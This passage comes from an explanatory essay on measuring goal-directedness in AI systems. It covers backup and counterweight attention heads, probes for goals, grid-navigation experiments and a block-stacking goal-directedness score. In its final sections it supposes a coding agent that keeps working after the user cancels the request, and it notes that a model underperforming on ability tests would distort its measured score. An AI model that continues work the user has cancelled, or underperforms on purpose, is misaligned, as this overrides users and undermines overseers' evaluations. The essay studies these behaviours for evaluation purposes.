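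GPT-2 small has 144 *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of them perform most of the task. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and three *name-mover heads* then copy the remaining name to the output.

The researchers disabled an attention head by replacing its output with its average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is right but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Setting the output to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average.

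Disabling the name movers caused other heads that don't normally copy the name to start copying it. These are called *backup name-mover heads*. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Disabling the three name movers reduced this lead by only 0.28, or about 11%. Disabling them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

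In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what a layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely next word. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let all the later layers respond.

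For most prompts and layers, the total effect of disabling a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because disabling a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output. In one example, McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention heads in layer 18, and those in layer 20 then contributed much more than before. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. The network had not been trained with random parts switched off, a method engineers sometimes use so that a network learns to work without them.

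Measuring the total effect is like removing the robot while its standby is free to act. Measuring the direct effect is like removing the robot while holding the standby idle, which is how theories of actual causation identify the route that produced the outcome in cases of preemption. An evaluator who measures only total effects may conclude that the name movers do little, and she will miss the backups if she disables one head at a time.

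### Spare parts or counterweights?

Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, looks for backups by disabling each candidate twice:

score = size of its effect with the main parts disabled − size of its effect with them intact

Suppose a delivery robot finds the recipient with a camera and has an equally good sonar as a backup. Disabling the sonar changes nothing while the camera works, but reduces deliveries from 80% to 50% when the camera is disabled. Measured by the change in the delivery rate, the sonar scores 0.3 and an indicator light scores 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant part can be indistinguishable under any method that examines parts one by one in the intact system, so telling the sonar from the light requires at least one measurement with the camera off.

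In GPT-2 small, their score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. To check that this wasn't merely a result of damaging the network, they searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those that did similar damage when disabled to disabling the name movers, and kept the 16 closest matches. Disabling these groups instead of the name movers gave only 40%.

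Finding the backups also improved the explanation of the circuit. Adding the heads that Gong and colleagues found reduced their measure of the proposed circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. On eight other models, the heads their method selected completed circuits better than the same number of random heads did. But the method requires the researcher to know the circuit's main parts already.

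Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that such backup parts are dormant. They suggest that compensation often comes from a *counterweight*, a part that always opposes the main one. It works like a car brake that is always slightly on and presses harder when the engine pushes harder. When the engine weakens, the brake eases off, so the car slows down less than expected, as if a backup engine had taken over.

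To test the idea, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened the signal from these *core* neurons gradually. A backup that switches on after a failure should do nothing new until the signal falls to some threshold, while a counterweight should respond in proportion:

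contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core's signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. γ is a fixed number that is negative for a counterweight. For example, if *own* is 1 and γ is −3, the part lowers the right answer's score by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the core's signal is gone, without switching between two modes.

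Of the 81 parts tested, 68 reliably followed such a line, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two strengths in between with a typical error of about 9% of a part's range. The size of γ was also related to how closely the network's fixed weights connected the part to the core.

This is good evidence that some apparent repair is really opposition that is always present but shrinks, though that may not explain every case. Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts based on which words those parts promote or suppress, and 13 of the 81 didn't pass their test. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A counterweight whose opposition shrinks has a smaller effect when the core is weak, so Gong and colleagues' score for it would be negative. The two methods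 may therefore detect different kinds of compensation.

Controlling for the size of the disturbance is useful when disabling part of a network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares disabling a block of a vision model with making a meaningless change of the same size in the same place. The model's compensation depended on what the block had computed, not just on the disturbance.

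Self-repair fits the wording of Tugby's definition of persistence, since a change inside the system compensates for a disturbance. But it is weak evidence that the network has a goal, because a counterweight weakens whenever the core's signal drops, whether or not the right answer serves any purpose. Successful repair also doesn't show that the disabled part had no role in pursuing a goal. For example, if an evaluator disables the part of a robot that stores the recipient's position and parcels still arrive, the robot may have a second copy of that position.

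### Reading goals from internal states

Researchers also look for the goal itself. They record a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and train a small classifier called a *probe* to predict something from them.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness in general. They ask whether a policy looks more like one that someone chose because it earns a lot of some reward, or like one that someone picked at random:

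G = P(policy, if chosen for a reward) / P(policy, if picked at random)

One method is to train a classifier to distinguish policies that were chosen for a reward from policies that were not. If the classifier starts with even odds and gives a policy an 80% chance of having been chosen for a reward, then G, the ratio of the two probabilities, is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the best single clue to goal-directedness was whether the policy stayed where it was. Policies that kept moving and kept more options open scored higher. This makes sense for most goals in such worlds, but it would lower the score of a robot that stays in its cupboard because it expects a reliable standby to deliver the parcel.

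Xu and Rivera then retrained Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every word fragment of each text, and others from one randomly chosen fragment. They likened the second kind of training to pursuing a rare reward, which requires looking further ahead. A probe trained on the copies' activations could tell the two kinds apart. It also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten fragments between the other two kinds.

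The probe therefore detects a real trace of how a model was trained, but this falls well short of showing that the model has a goal. A model that learned from one fragment per text is not obviously more goal-directed than one that learned from every fragment. Validating the probe would require showing that its score predicts some independent sign of goal pursuit, such as finding a new route when something blocks the old one.

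*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises more general objections to probes. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe trained on some of them may fail on others. A system also need not represent its whole goal. For example, a mouse looking for cheese may notice only that it is looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention research in which mouse brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task rather than representing one particular goal.

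Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded. This seems premature, since they concede that the probes may have been unsuitable, and sorting points into two groups is a very minimal example of a goal. Their probes also examined fixed weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's examined activations. The experiment is a good reason not to expect probes for goals to work automatically, but it isn't a good reason to think they never will.

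### A map that the agent may not be using

More recent work looks for several things that pursuing a goal requires, rather than a single mark of goal-directedness. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model released by OpenAI in 2025. The model saw a text version of a grid with walls and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

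The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit of moving in one direction.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It found walls less reliably than the goal and the agent, which it located slightly imprecisely. Even in the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the goal and the agent were each less than two steps off on average.

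With such a decoded map, we can judge the agent by its own apparent beliefs, as the example of Alice and her painting-destroying button seemed to require. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

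That may be true, but the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a map with a random goal position would make many mistakes look right. In full mazes, where usually only one move is right, the figure fell to 37%. The agent's moves also matched the best route on the real grid somewhat more often than the best route on the single most likely decoded map. The match with the decoded maps improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal.

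The researchers also found traces of plans in the model's activations. Before the model started reasoning, a probe of these activations predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5%. The probe was better at predicting the first five moves together before the reasoning than after it, but it still got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. To reduce the risk that the probe was planning the route itself, the researchers made it predict all the moves at once and tried probes of different sizes. The largest wasn't the best overall.

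But a probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. If the model relied on that information, it should have moved differently. The probes had read the map at the markers just before the model's reply, but replacing a single layer's activations at markers of this kind had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the text describes the grid or just before the model output its move.

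There are at least two explanations for this. The map the probe read may be a by-product that plays no part in choosing a move, or the model may use the map but have other copies, so that the remaining layers make up for the change. Conditional co-ablation suggests a way to tell these apart. A researcher could first change the other likely copies, then check whether changing the probed layer makes any further difference. Arghal and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open.

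*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, proposes intervention-based tests for a closely related distinction, between merely appearing to have a goal and having mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one. The grid experiments are partial evidence of storage, because the goal's position can be read from the model. They don't yet show that the model uses the stored position to stay on course.

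Even if the recipient's stored position affects what the robot does, that wouldn't show what the robot's goal is, because a robot that avoids her also needs to know where she is. An evaluator would have to change the stored position and see whether the robot moves towards the new position or away from it.

### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, return to behaviour but try to separate effort from skill. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

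GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if its abilities are poor, and one that does no better than random scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the agent's abilities.

All their tasks involve stacking blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high:

- In *Information Gathering*, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It doesn't know their heights but can measure them as often as it likes, with random errors of around 10%.
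- In *Cognitive Effort*, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- *Plan and Execute* adds the work of building those towers. One action in five is replaced with a random one, and one status update in five contains a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- The *Combined* task requires the model to measure the blocks as well.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For Information Gathering, they asked the model for the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it thinks are tallest. If towers average 15 centimetres with random pairs, 17 with the simulated builder and 16 with the model, the model scores 0.5.

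Experiments in March and April 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. In tasks that involved measuring blocks, every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

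Everitt and colleagues found that text length didn't explain the drop, although longer texts can make language models less accurate. The score also differed from task success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. It's unclear how far the results apply to today's much stronger models.

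We can also use the formula to calculate a score for the invented corridor example. A robot that always uses its eyesight finds the right door 80% of the time, and a random robot 50%. Suppose the robot we are scoring sometimes doesn't look, and finds the right door only 65% of the time. Without a standby, it scores (0.65 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.5. A correcting standby multiplies both differences by 1 − r, so the score is still 0.5 when r is 0.9. At r = 1 the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, for the same reason that MEG for delivery drops to zero there.

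But the score does fall if the robot knows about the standby and looking drains its battery. In the earlier example, once r passes two thirds, the robot picks doors at random and scores 0, although it values deliveries just as much. Everitt and colleagues recognise this kind of trade-off. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and these background goals can discourage it from measuring a block many times. Everitt and colleagues' score is therefore better evidence of how hard a model works for the goal in its prompt than of whether it has that goal.

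They also assume that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks used to measure its abilities. If it underperforms on those tasks too, its estimated ability will be too low and its score too high.

### When the tower falls down

A more direct test of fallback plans would block an agent's first route to a harmless goal and record what it does next. Everitt and colleagues' *Falling Tower* task comes fairly close. They asked each model to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could then give up or start again. Models with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more, but the Gemini models did not fit this pattern.

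Rebuilding after a setback shows persistence, but it doesn't show that the agent searches for other means, since it can repeat what it did before. In one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, a locked door blocks the way to the goal and the agent has to fetch a key. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded every time. The task requires an intermediate step, but the prompt explained what keys and doors do, and there was no other route to choose.

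In their most informative variation, Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who had seen only the grids with doors might have concluded that the model fetches keys purely because they help it reach the goal.

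A direct test could use the coding agent from the beginning, which writes a missing function itself when it can't download a library. It might do this because it wants the program to work, because it wants to do what the user asked, or because it has learned to write more code after any error message. These explanations predict the same behaviour until an evaluator changes something else:

| What drives the agent | The function is still missing | The function turns up elsewhere on the computer | The user cancels the request |
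|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the program to work | writes the function | uses the one it found | has a reason to continue |
| It wants to do what the user asks | writes the function | uses the one it found | stops |
| It writes code after any error | writes the function | writes the function | writes the function if it sees another error |

The middle test guarantees the outcome, as in Ward and colleagues' experiments on intention. It is better to let the agent find the function itself, because it may read an announcement in the prompt as an instruction to stop. As a control, the evaluator can leave an irrelevant function of the same length in the same place. If the agent stops writing then too, it may be reacting to any new file.

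Cancelling the request tests whether an agent's goal depends on the user wanting it done. An agent that stops may still have had a goal that depended on the request, just as people at work pursue many goals only because someone asked them to. An agent that continues might have misunderstood the cancellation, so the evaluator should check that it can say what the user now wants.

The wording of the original prompt matters as well. If it says "if the download fails, write the function yourself", an agent that does so is only following instructions, which is little evidence that it can find a second route itself. In some tasks, Everitt and colleagues had to hint that a first guess might not be the best one before all the models reliably considered alternatives. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when they added a sentence telling it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer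 didn't matter, though encouragement didn't bring it close to its full ability. Evaluators should therefore try neutral, encouraging and discouraging prompts before attributing persistence to the agent rather than to the prompt.

Repetition can also be misleading evidence of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of measurements as another sign of it, but found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. An agent that retries a download server a hundred times while the server is down may be stuck in the same way. If it is retrying to get a software library, it should stop when it finds a copy on the computer.

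Finally, an agent may give up because it doesn't know how to write the function. The evaluator can check this by asking it to write the same function in a separate session, without a failed download. If it can't, its giving up shows a lack of skill. If it can, she still has to find out whether it didn't think of writing the function or didn't consider the program worth the trouble.
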